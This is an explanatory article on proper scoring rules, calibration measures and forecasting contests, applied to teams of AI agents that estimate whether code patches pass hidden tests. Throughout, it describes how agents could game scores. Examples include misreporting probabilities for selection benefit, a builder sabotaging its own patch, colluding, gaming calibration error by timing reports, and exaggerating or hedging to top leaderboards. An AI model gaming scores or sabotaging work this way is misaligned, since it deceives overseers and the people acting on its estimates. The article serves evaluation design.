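# Getting calibrated probabilities from teams of AI agents, and how the agents can game the score

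## What calibration, proper scores and agent roles are

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. Since about 1950, meteorologists, statisticians and economists have worked on how to grade such forecasts once the outcome is known, and how to pay forecasters so that they earn the most by stating their real opinion. Their main tool for both is the *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Weather services used scoring rules to grade human rain forecasters long before computers produced the forecasts. Developers now use them to grade AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps) and teams of agents with different jobs.

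The example throughout is a team of four agents. A builder writes a patch, a change to a program that should fix a reported fault. A tester tries to break the patch. A reviewer reads and assesses it. A coordinator collects the others' probabilities and decides whether to ship the patch. All four state a probability that the patch will pass a set of hidden tests, which none of them can see and which someone runs afterwards. An agent's *role* is its job in the team, and it determines what the agent gets to see and what it stands to gain. An agent's *belief* is the probability that best describes what it expects, given its information, and its *report* is the probability it states.

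*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested most of the roles in this team. Coding agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software faults that need changes across several files. Other agents on the same models estimated the chance of success, some before any code existed, some during the work, and some afterwards as reviewers of the finished patch. The reviewers' estimates averaged 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, but the patches passed 35%, 22% and 27% of the time, respectively.

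### Honest, calibrated, accurate

An agent reviewing patches can be sincere and still give poor probabilities. It is *honest* when it reports the probability it believes. It is *calibrated* when about 70% of the patches it gives a 70% chance of passing do pass, and likewise for every other probability. It is *accurate* when it gives high probabilities to patches that pass and low probabilities to patches that fail.

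An honest agent can be badly miscalibrated, because its belief can be wrong. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, a reviewer saw a plausible one-line fix and gave it an 85% chance of working. A second reviewer, told to look for bugs, noticed that later code would still drop the new field from the output and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. The first reviewer had looked for and found reasons the patch would work, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything.

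A calibrated agent can also be useless. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the overall frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, though hardly an informative one. An agent that answers "35%" to every GPT patch in the experiment above is perfectly calibrated on those tasks, but it doesn't help a coordinator choose which patches to ship. The agent might not even be honest, since it could have read a patch, seen that it was broken, and answered 35% anyway.

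Honesty is the hardest of the three to check, since nobody observes beliefs directly. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked the same models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient, also knowing the decision should not help to predict the true diagnosis. By the paper's main statistical test, it did help in all 16 combinations of four medical tasks and four model configurations. The effect was mostly small. Adding the decision cut prediction error by 5 to 6% on average for two settings of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1 (for two of these three the uncertainty interval includes zero), and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. As Yamin and colleagues note, a model that passed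 the test could still be misreporting on purpose.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

If nobody can see the belief, the next best thing is a payment under which stating it is the agent's best policy. Write *r* for the report, and let *y* be 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. The Brier score, which goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is

$$1-(r-y)^2.$$

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the outcome that occurred. It is ln *r* if the patch passes and ln(1 − *r*) if it fails. Higher is better for both scores. Most published "Brier scores" are the squared gap alone, here called the Brier loss, for which lower is better. Some authors use a version that is twice as large on yes/no questions.

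Suppose the reviewer's belief is *p*. It expects the patch to pass with probability *p*, so its expected Brier score for a report *r* is

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-r^2].$$

(The version in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) leaves out the added 1, which changes nothing about which report is best.) Multiplying out and completing the square gives

$$1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2.$$

The agent controls only the last term. That term is zero when *r* equals *p* and lowers the expected score otherwise, so the honest report is the only one that maximizes the expected score. This property is called *strictly proper*. If the agent believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.79 − 0.2² = 0.75. In general, misreporting lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between the report and the belief.

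More obvious formulas fail to make honest reporting the best strategy. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) starts with the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the reviewer's belief is 0.7 and they report *r*, their expected score is 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.4*r*. This is highest at *r* = 1, so the reviewer can raise their expected score from 0.58 to 0.70 by claiming certainty instead of reporting 0.7.

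The linear score is easy to adopt by accident. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among fixed options, points out that if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward equals the probability the model puts on the right option. That expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so the reward trains the model to choose the right answer but leaves its probabilities meaningless.

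Grading only the verdict has a different defect. If the reviewer gets a point whenever its report falls on the correct side of 0.5, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 all get the same score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that no report has a higher expected score than an honest one, but many false reports do equally well.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected value, *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), has slope *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *p*. For the same reviewer, an honest report has an expected score of about −0.61, and a report of 0.9 has one of about −0.76. The two scores differ most at the extremes. An agent that reports 1 on a patch that fails loses one point under the Brier score and infinitely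 many under the logarithmic score. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. People who train models on it usually set a minimum probability for each outcome so that a single confident miss cannot outweigh all the other results.

Under the Brier score, an agent does best by reporting the probability it believes, because the score is strictly proper, but it loses little by reporting a slightly different one. An agent that overstates its probability by 0.1 loses 0.01 points on average.

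### Splitting the Brier loss

The derivation so far concerns one report and one belief. Over many patches, the average Brier loss splits into three parts:

$$\text{loss}=\text{uncertainty}+\text{calibration term}-\text{discrimination term}.$$

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of all patches that pass. It depends on the patches, so no agent can change it by reporting differently. The calibration term is the squared gap between each report and the pass rate of the patches that received that report, averaged over patches. The discrimination term is the squared gap between that pass rate and *b*, averaged the same way. It is large when the agent's reports separate patches that pass from patches that fail, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. Bröcker derives the same split for every strictly proper score, calling the calibration term reliability and the discrimination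 term resolution.

In this example, 40 of 100 patches pass. The tester and the reviewer sort the patches into the same two piles of 50, one with 35 passes and the other with 5, but they assign different probabilities to the piles. The builder gives every patch a 0.8 probability of passing.

| Agent | Reports | Uncertainty | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
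| Always states the base rate | 0.4 on all | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Builder | 0.8 on all | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Tester | 0.9 on 50, 0.3 on 50 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Reviewer | 0.7 on 50, 0.1 on 50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The tester is miscalibrated but still more useful than the perfectly calibrated agent in the first row. Subtracting 0.2 from all the tester's reports makes it equivalent to the reviewer. Subtracting 0.4 from the builder's reports makes it equivalent to the base-rate agent, and no correction can make it better than that. A coordinator with a record of past reports can correct an agent's calibration, but it cannot add information that the reports never contained.

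The real reviewers are much like this builder. On the GPT patches, 35% of which passed, uncertainty is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. A constant answer of 35% would therefore have beaten the reviewers, whose Brier loss was 0.40, as well as the bug-hunting reviewers (0.31) and the agents that estimated before the work began (0.33). The same holds for Gemini and Claude. However, the agents don't know the pass rate in advance. Kaddour and colleagues also fitted a correction curve to the GPT reviewers' estimates after the fact, which reduced the calibration error (the average gap between reported probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.42 to 0.01. A rising curve like this doesn't change discrimination, which was already poor. The chance that a passing patch had received a higher estimate than a failing one was 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50.

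*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) offers a finer version of the split that suits a team with roles. It compares predictors at nested levels of information. Suppose the reviewer sees only the patch, while the tester sees the patch and a set of test runs. The reviewer's expected loss is then the sum of three parts: its shortfall from the best probability anyone could state from the patch alone, the improvement that the test runs would have allowed, and the uncertainty that remains even with both. The second part is the reason to have a tester, but it is the most that the test runs could help, and agents may gain less. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, agents that estimated *before* seeing a patch separated successes from failures slightly better than reviewers who had seen it, on all three models. With 100 tasks, none of those differences is statistically significant, but there is no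 sign that the extra information helped.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that honesty is best took several things for granted, and a team of agents can break every one of them.

Honest reporting is the agent's best strategy only under four assumptions. The first is that the score is the agent's only payoff. If the builder also gains when its patch ships, reporting 0.9 when it believes 0.7 lowers its expected score by 0.04, so any *selection benefit* above 0.04 makes the inflated report worthwhile. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) describes such a report as rewarded twice. The second is that someone observes the outcome. A coordinator that runs the hidden tests only on patches it ships will never score the pessimistic reports that got a patch rejected. The third is that the agent cannot affect the event. A builder that reports 0 and then sabotages its own patch is certain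 to score 1, while honest work has an expected score of 0.79. The fourth is that agents act separately, without *collusion*, in which they choose their reports jointly to raise their total payoff.

Proper scoring also tacitly assumes that the agent cares about its *expected* score and is indifferent to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the quadratic (Brier) rule is not proper for agents that dislike risk. For example, an agent that values the square root of its Brier score and holds a belief of 0.7 does best by hedging toward 0.5 and reporting about 0.65. A known remedy is to reward the agent with a transformed score that cancels its attitude to risk, here the square of the Brier score. But whoever sets the reward has to know that attitude, and Yamin and colleagues argue that any specific assumption about a language model's preferences is hard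 to justify.

This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops measuring what it was chosen for once it becomes a target. Strict propriety is a partial defence. As long as its assumptions hold, an agent maximises its expected score only by reporting its belief. Calibration error lacks this property, because an agent can get a perfect score by always stating the base rate. But strict propriety covers only the reported probabilities. The hidden tests are a stand-in for software that works. If builders get better at passing such tests without getting better at fixing faults, every probability in the team can stay calibrated while the coordinator ships worse patches.

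### What an incentive is for a language model

A human forecaster can be assumed to want money. For a language model "incentive" has two quite different meanings.

The first is a training reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, had GPT-OSS-120B answer each of about 7,000 questions about news events eight times. They scored each stated probability against what happened and adjusted the model so that answers scoring above their group's average became more likely. This works even if the model has no goal of scoring well. The proof that a score is proper describes the result of unlimited training, and actual training stops well short of that. They trained the model separately on five strictly proper scores, all of which give the highest expected score to honest reports. On 965 new questions, the calibration error ranged from 0.043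 with the logarithmic score to 0.095 with a score that puts most of its weight on reports near 0.5. It was 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.110 for the untrained model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

The second meaning is a payoff described in the prompt. The model is told that a squared-error rule will grade its answer, but is otherwise unchanged. When Yamin and colleagues tried this, the reports from both settings of GPT-5 and from DeepSeek R1 moved about as much as when the researchers repeated the ordinary question. Llama's moved substantially more, but that doesn't show that they came closer to a belief. Pasting the Brier formula into the reviewer's instructions therefore gives no assurance that the theorem applies, because nothing shows that the reviewer maximises that score.

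## Choosing what to score: accuracy, calibration error or rank

After a few hundred patches, whoever runs the team has each agent's reports and outcomes, and needs one number for deciding which agents to reward or replace. The usual candidates are the average Brier or logarithmic score, the calibration error, and the agent's rank. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, so an agent rewarded by its average score does best by reporting honestly, while one rewarded by calibration error or rank can often do better by misreporting. However, the average score reflects luck more than skill unless there are many questions.

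### Calibration error favours vague reports

Suppose 50 patches each have a 0.8 probability of passing, another 50 each have a 0.2 probability, and the reviewer knows which are which. An evaluator computes the reviewer's calibration error over groups of patches that received the same reported probability.

An honest reviewer's reports form two groups of 50. The reports are exactly right, but chance still moves each group's pass rate by several percentage points, so the expected error is about 0.045. A reviewer who reports 0.5 on every patch produces one group of 100. Extra passes among the good patches can then offset extra failures among the bad ones, so the expected error falls to about 0.032.

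| Reports | Expected calibration error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on 50, 0.2 on 50 (honest) | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 on all 100 | 0.032 | 0.25 |

The reviewer cuts its calibration error by almost 30% by throwing away everything it knows about the patches.

Making finer distinctions raises an honest agent's calibration error. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), the true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Each honest report then forms its own group, with a pass rate of 0 or 1, so the calibration error is at least 1/3 however many events there are. An agent that always reports 0.5 has an error that shrinks toward zero as the number of events grows. Evaluators usually put similar reports into bins (0.7 to 0.8, say), which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues proved that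 under the earlier calibration measures, including binned ones, an agent never raises its error by replacing all its reports with their average, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. For the plain calibration error, this is because merging groups lets positive and negative gaps cancel and can't create new ones.

Calibration error can favor a less informed forecaster even when no agent is gaming the score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question about each. A forecaster that gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One in five of its 10% forecasts comes true and none of its 0.5% forecasts do, so its calibration error is about 0.01. But its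 Brier loss is lower, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

### A truthful measure for batches

Hartline and colleagues call a calibration measure *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. (For an agent deciding what to report, its beliefs take the place of the true probabilities.) Their averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB, is the first measure of calibration to meet this definition exactly. It works on a batch, meaning that the agent commits to all its reports before it sees any outcome:

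1. Pick a cut-off *q* at random between 0 and 1. Reports below *q* go in one bin and the rest in the other.
2. In each bin, add up the reports, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the difference.
3. Add the two squares and divide by *T*², where *T* is the number of events.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

In symbols, with reports *r* and outcomes *y*,

$$\text{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right)\right].$$

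It works because the variances of independent events add. In each bin, the expected square is the squared gap between the sum of the reports and the sum of the true probabilities, plus the variance of the number of events that happen. The variances of the two bins add up to the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all events, however the agent's reports divide the events between the bins. The agent can influence only the squared gaps, which are zero when it is honest. By contrast, the ordinary squared version of binned calibration error divides each bin's square by the bin's size. Noise then adds more to the error when the reports are spread over more bins, so an agent gains by putting its reports into fewer of them.

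In the example with 100 patches, the honest reviewer has an expected ATB of 16/100², or 0.0016. The reviewer that always reports 0.5 also gets 0.0016, because with exactly 50 good and 50 bad patches its reports add up to the right total. On a fixed batch, truthfulness only means that no misreport does better. Honest reporting becomes the only optimal strategy when the batch is a random sample. If each patch is equally likely to be good or bad, the constant reviewer's expected error rises to 0.0025, while the honest reviewer's stays at 0.0016. Both errors go to zero as the batch grows, which is correct because a constant report at the base rate is calibrated. So ATB removes the reward for vagueness, but it is still a poor guide to which agent is more useful.

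### Cancelling past errors

A tester that learns each patch's result before judging the next has another way to game the measure. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic example. Patches arrive in threes, with one that has a 50% chance of passing, one certain to fail and one certain to pass. An honest tester reports 0.5, 0 and 1 as their probabilities of passing. Over 100 triples, the 50% patches usually don't split evenly between passes and failures, so the honest tester's calibration error averages about 0.013.

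A strategic tester also reports 0.5 on the first patch in each triple. If that patch passes, the tester reports 0.5 again on the patch it knows will fail. If the first patch fails, it reports 0.5 on the one it knows will pass. Exactly one of the two patches given 0.5 therefore passes in every triple, and the tester's calibration error is zero. But it has given the coordinator a probability of 0.5 for 100 patches whose outcomes it knew, which doubles its Brier loss from 0.083 to 0.167.

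The trick also works when no event is close to certain. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that whenever events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, some strategy beats honest reporting on *smooth calibration error*, a version that treats nearly equal reports as similar. Over *T* events, the honest forecaster's total error grows like the square root of *T*, while the strategic forecaster's grows only like a power of log *T*. They fixed this by computing the smooth error on random subsets of the events and averaging the results. A forecaster that balances its errors over the whole sequence can't also balance them in most of the subsets at once. Under this measure, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error.

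*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proves that a better measure can't close the gap entirely. The result applies to a forecaster that predicts yes/no events in sequence, knows their true probabilities and sees each outcome before its next report. In this setting, a measure can't be exactly truthful, even if the events are independent, if it is both *complete* (the error of a calibrated forecaster vanishes as events accumulate) and *sound* (the error of a miscalibrated forecaster doesn't).

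The proof is easiest to follow for a measure that ignores the order of events. Let the first half of the patches be coin flips and the second half certain to pass, and suppose every patch in the first half fails. An honest agent has then reported 0.5 for a run of patches that all failed, and reporting 1 for the second half won't correct that mismatch. If it keeps reporting 0.5 instead, half of all the patches will have passed by the end, and its record will look perfectly calibrated. Over a long enough sequence, a sound and complete measure must assign a lower error to the record that looks perfect. So an agent that is honest except in this one case has a lower expected error than an agent that is always honest. With ten coin flips, the case comes up once in 1,024 sequences on average. Gokul and colleagues extend the argument to measures that take order into account.

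The gain that the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence, so the theorem rules out perfection without showing that agents have much to win. Gokul and colleagues also give an approximate remedy. They take an existing calibration measure, subtract an allowance τ for sampling error, set negative results to zero, and add a small multiple λ of the average Brier loss:

$$\max(\text{error}-\tau,\,0)+\lambda\cdot\text{average Brier loss}.$$

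An honest agent rarely exceeds the allowance, so its penalty is little more than the Brier term, which honest reports minimize in expectation. When the score is built from smooth calibration error, the honest agent's expected error is at most the lowest achievable error times a factor that approaches 1 very fast as *T* grows.

That guarantee is for long sequences, and the allowance is large in short ones. For *T* questions, it is *T*^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1/2. With α = 1/4, the allowance is about 0.18 on 965 questions, the size of Turtel and colleagues' test set. Their untrained model had a calibration error of 0.110 on the ordinary measure, so the calibration part of the formula would probably not have penalised it. A larger α lowers the allowance but weakens the guarantee.

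Because the coordinator acts on the reports, a low calibration error should also guarantee that nobody who follows the forecasts ends up much worse off than by acting on the overall base rate. Qiao and Zhao (2025) proved in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that a complete measure with this guarantee can't be even approximately truthful on every sequence. The conflict comes from decisions that flip at a sharp threshold, such as "ship above 0.7". It mostly disappears if a little random noise shifts each true probability, so that the probabilities rarely fall exactly on a threshold. For that case, Qiao and Zhao construct a measure that is truthful and provides the guarantee, up to a modest factor.

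The simplest way to avoid these problems is to reward agents with a proper score and use calibration error only to check whether their reports need correcting. Agents then have no reason to fake a low calibration error, because they aren't rewarded for it.

### Prizes for first place

A proper score stops being proper if the reward isn't proportional to it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose bonus depends on the Brier score passing a threshold. A prize for first place works the same way, with the rivals' scores as the threshold.

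Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show the effect with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the probability is 0.8, and the second believes and reports 0.9. If the first forecaster reports honestly, it wins only when the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a probability of 0.2. If it reports anything above 0.9, it wins when the event happens, so it thinks its chance of winning is 0.8.

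Asking more questions doesn't fix this if the questions depend on each other. Suppose every patch in a contest relies on an update to some library. If the update ships, they all pass; otherwise, they all fail. Every agent thinks the update has a 0.6 probability of shipping. The honest agents report 0.6 for every patch, and one agent reports 1. If the update ships, that agent's average Brier score is 1 and the others' is 0.84. If it doesn't, the scores are 0 and 0.64. So the agent that claims certainty comes first 60% of the time, no matter how many patches or honest rivals there are. In a field of ten, it would win a tenth of the time if it were honest too. Claiming certainty gives it an expected score of 0.60, which is 0.16 less than an honest agent's.

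The outcomes don't have to be completely dependent, either. In a toy example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin decides whether a long series of further flips lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. A forecaster who always reports 2/3 has an expected log score per flip of −0.64 if the flips favor heads and −0.87 if they favor tails. For one who always reports 1/3, the scores are reversed. The honest report of 1/2 scores −0.69 in both cases, which is the best average of the three, but over a long series it almost always loses to whichever of the other two matched the hidden coin's result.

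People do this in real contests. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, to predict US college basketball results. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

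### Hedging by the favourite

Exaggeration raises the variance of a forecaster's score, which helps a contestant who is behind, but one who is far ahead benefits from lower variance. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster may therefore *hedge*, reporting probabilities closer to its rivals' than its true beliefs are, and that this incentive can remain no matter how many events are forecast.

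Monroe and colleagues consider a contest in which one contestant knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing and report 0.5. If the likelier outcome of each event has a probability of 0.9, a contestant who reports 0.9 gets a better Brier score than the others when more than 70% of the likelier outcomes occur. A contestant who reports 0.7 needs only more than 60%, so reporting 0.7 wins whenever reporting 0.9 would, and also when the share is between 60% and 70%. Monroe and colleagues proved that with 32 or more events, hedging by 0.2 in this way is strictly better than staying within about 0.04 of the truth, as long as the others are roughly honest. Such contests therefore have no equilibrium in which everyone is roughly honest.

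With 32 events, hedging reduces the favourite's chance of losing from about 8 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 100,000. This incentive to hedge is real but very weak, and I wouldn't expect every forecaster to find it.

 

MacKay recalls hedging when he was leading his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament with a few games to go. He switched to much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the runner-up had been submitting all along.

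Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay approximately honest if each is unsure enough about the outcomes and the other's reports, and puts its own chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. In that range, each small gain in score raises the chance of winning by about the same amount, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. More events bring the reports closer to the contestants' beliefs, but only while the contestants remain evenly matched, and over many events a small difference in skill becomes a safe lead. With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues conjecture that even skilled forecasters then exaggerate.

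### Proposed repairs

Some fixes leave the contest as it is and limit what contestants know. MacKay proposes collecting all forecasts in advance, so that nobody can adjust theirs to the standings. Monroe and colleagues suggest publishing less on the leaderboard. Neither fix makes honesty strictly optimal, and Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can if it picks the winner by a deterministic rule. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, but an agent can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some misreports must do as well as the truth.

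Their alternative is a lottery. For a single event with *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\,(\text{own score}-\text{average score of the others}).$$

With Brier scores between 0 and 1, these chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with its own score, so it maximises that chance by maximising its expected score. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival at 0.9 expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports honestly and 49.4% if it reports 0.95. The drawback is that both chances are near 50%, so the lottery on one event is close to a coin toss.

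When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows. But the guarantee of honest reporting holds only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, so it doesn't cover a contest in which every patch depends on the same library.

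These lotteries also need many events, a number that grows like *n* log *n* for *n* forecasters. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mechanism that needs on the order of log(*n*)/ε² events to pick a forecaster within ε of the best, the same rate as an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. The mechanism draws the winner at random, with odds that rise steeply with total score, and forecasters report approximately what they believe. Ignoring constants, going from 10 forecasters to 300 multiplies the events needed by about 2.5 under this mechanism and by about 74 under the event lotteries.

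*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no meaningful competition is known to have used either mechanism, partly because organisers dislike choosing a winner at random. It proposes a deterministic method that scores each forecaster against the best combination of the other forecasters' predictions, calculated after the outcomes are known. This could be the average of the most accurate few percent, for example. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster who said 0.06 is compared with something like 0.04 instead of 1.

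On real forecasting data, Srinivasan and colleagues found that WOMAC predicted forecasters' scores and ranks on held-out questions better than the standard contest did. The case for its incentives is indirect, because they proved that honesty can be an equilibrium when the organiser scores forecasts against the *true* probabilities, which WOMAC only estimates. They also assume that forecasters err independently, which is doubtful for agents built on the same language model. If most of the agents make the same mistake, the combined prediction may repeat it, and an agent that avoided the mistake would then lose points for disagreeing.

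A developer scoring software agents can give each agent its own average score as its reward, which is easier than awarding a single prize. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organisations prefer a single prize because it attracts publicity and costs less than paying everyone, but neither reason applies when the reward is just a number in a program.

### Leaderboards for language models

Developers still rank language models against each other, and the best performers are the most likely to be used further. Paleka and colleagues argue that this recreates the contest problem. A model forecasting 2025 politics from September 2024 should average over both possible winners of the US presidential election, but it would have a better chance of topping a leaderboard if it picked one winner and answered every question as if that result were certain.

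Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether any language model does this. They point out that a deliberate bet on one scenario would require consistency from one question to the next, and models are not very consistent. Human contestants have admitted to gaming the score, but gaming by language models is so far a prediction. A leaderboard can mislead even without gaming. If developers test many models with different biases, one of them will probably be overconfident in the direction that events happened to take, and its score will overstate its skill.

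Paleka and colleagues documented other faults that have nothing to do with incentives. Most of them come from *backtesting*, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened as though it were at an earlier date:

- **The question reveals the answer.** If a test asks whether something will happen by 2036 and the question has already been settled, it almost certainly happened. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark, and at least 10% in another, were of this kind.
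- **Searches return later information.** Search engines apply date limits unreliably. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.
- **Models copy human forecasts.** Many questions come from prediction markets whose prices a model can look up, so a model that "matches the crowd" may be repeating it.
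- **The mix of questions is lopsided.** In ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark, 3,353 of 6,402 questions concerned security and defence, and nearly all of those came from a single database of armed conflicts.

The mix of questions affects how agents rank, even with a proper score. Suppose half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. An agent that predicts the 5% group perfectly but forecasts 50% on every question in the other group has a Brier loss of 0.125. An agent that forecasts 5% on every question in the 5% group but lowers its loss on the other group from 0.25 to 0.15 has a loss of about 0.10, so it ranks higher. Wrongly recorded outcomes also distort the logarithmic score. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and true probabilities are spread evenly, an agent scores best by never forecasting below about 9% or above about 91%.

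Paleka and colleagues argue that such faults make published results hard to trust, though they don't claim to have shown that the results are wrong. They recommend guarding against bets on a single scenario by testing over several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that no one election or pandemic affects all the periods.

### How many questions separate skill from luck

Even when all agents report honestly, the better agent often gets a worse average Brier score. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.5, and a perfect forecaster competes with one that is off by *e* on every question, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The error raises the second forecaster's expected Brier score by *e*² per question, which makes it worse. But on any one question the error may happen to point toward the outcome, so the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation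 of *e*, which is much larger than *e*² when *e* is small. Over *N* questions, the expected total gap is *Ne*² and its standard deviation is *e*√*N*, so the expected gap is *e*√*N* standard deviations. It takes 4/*e*² questions for the expected gap to reach two standard deviations.

MacKay worked this out for an error of 0.1. The other calculated figures below use the same method. Aldous (2019) got similar results in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* by simulating tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95.

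| Typical error | Chance of beating a perfect forecaster, 100 questions (calculated) | Same, simulated by Aldous | 400 questions (calculated) | Questions for a two-standard-deviation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31% | 27% | 16% | 1,600 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 13% | 2% | 400 |
| 0.20 | 2% | 1% | under 0.01% | 100 |

A tournament doesn't always identify the better of two imperfect forecasters. In Aldous's simulations, a forecaster with a typical error of 0.10 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78% of tournaments, and beat one with an error of 0.20 in 92%.

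In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but MacKay gives a rule that doesn't need them. If two agents' reports typically differ by δ, chance gives the difference between their average Brier scores a standard deviation of at most δ/√*N* over *N* questions. For reports that differ by 0.1, over 100 questions, a gap above 0.02 (twice that maximum) is unlikely to be chance. MacKay's winning margin in 2010 was 0.002, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. The bug-hunting reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment beat the ordinary ones by 0.09 over 100 tasks, which is also unlikely to be chance by this rule unless the two sets of reports typically differed by more than 0.45.

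Picking the best of many agents is even harder. Aldous simulated 300 contestants with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, again on 100 questions. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score, so they effectively compete as one contestant. The weaker ones err in different directions, and with so many of them, a few will happen to err toward the actual outcomes. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, for example with errors from 0.1 to 0.4, better forecasters were again more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect.

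Aldous warns that his contestants err independently, whereas real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. Agents that share a language model may therefore have far fewer than 300 separate chances to get lucky. But dependence between questions makes evaluation harder, because all these calculations count independent questions. If a thousand patches all succeed or fail depending on one library update, they count as a single question.

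## Training one agent to report its confidence

The scores so far measure an agent whose behavior is already fixed. A developer can also train the agent on a score, so that higher-scoring behavior becomes more common. But most training of this kind uses a reward that doesn't depend on probabilities.

### Why paying only for right answers encourages guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, which is more than the 0 for "I don't know", so training favours guessing.

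Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared such models to students who guess on a hard exam. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they argue that benchmarks encourage models to keep guessing, because developers choose between models by accuracy and the vast majority of popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. One of their examples is SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. It is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

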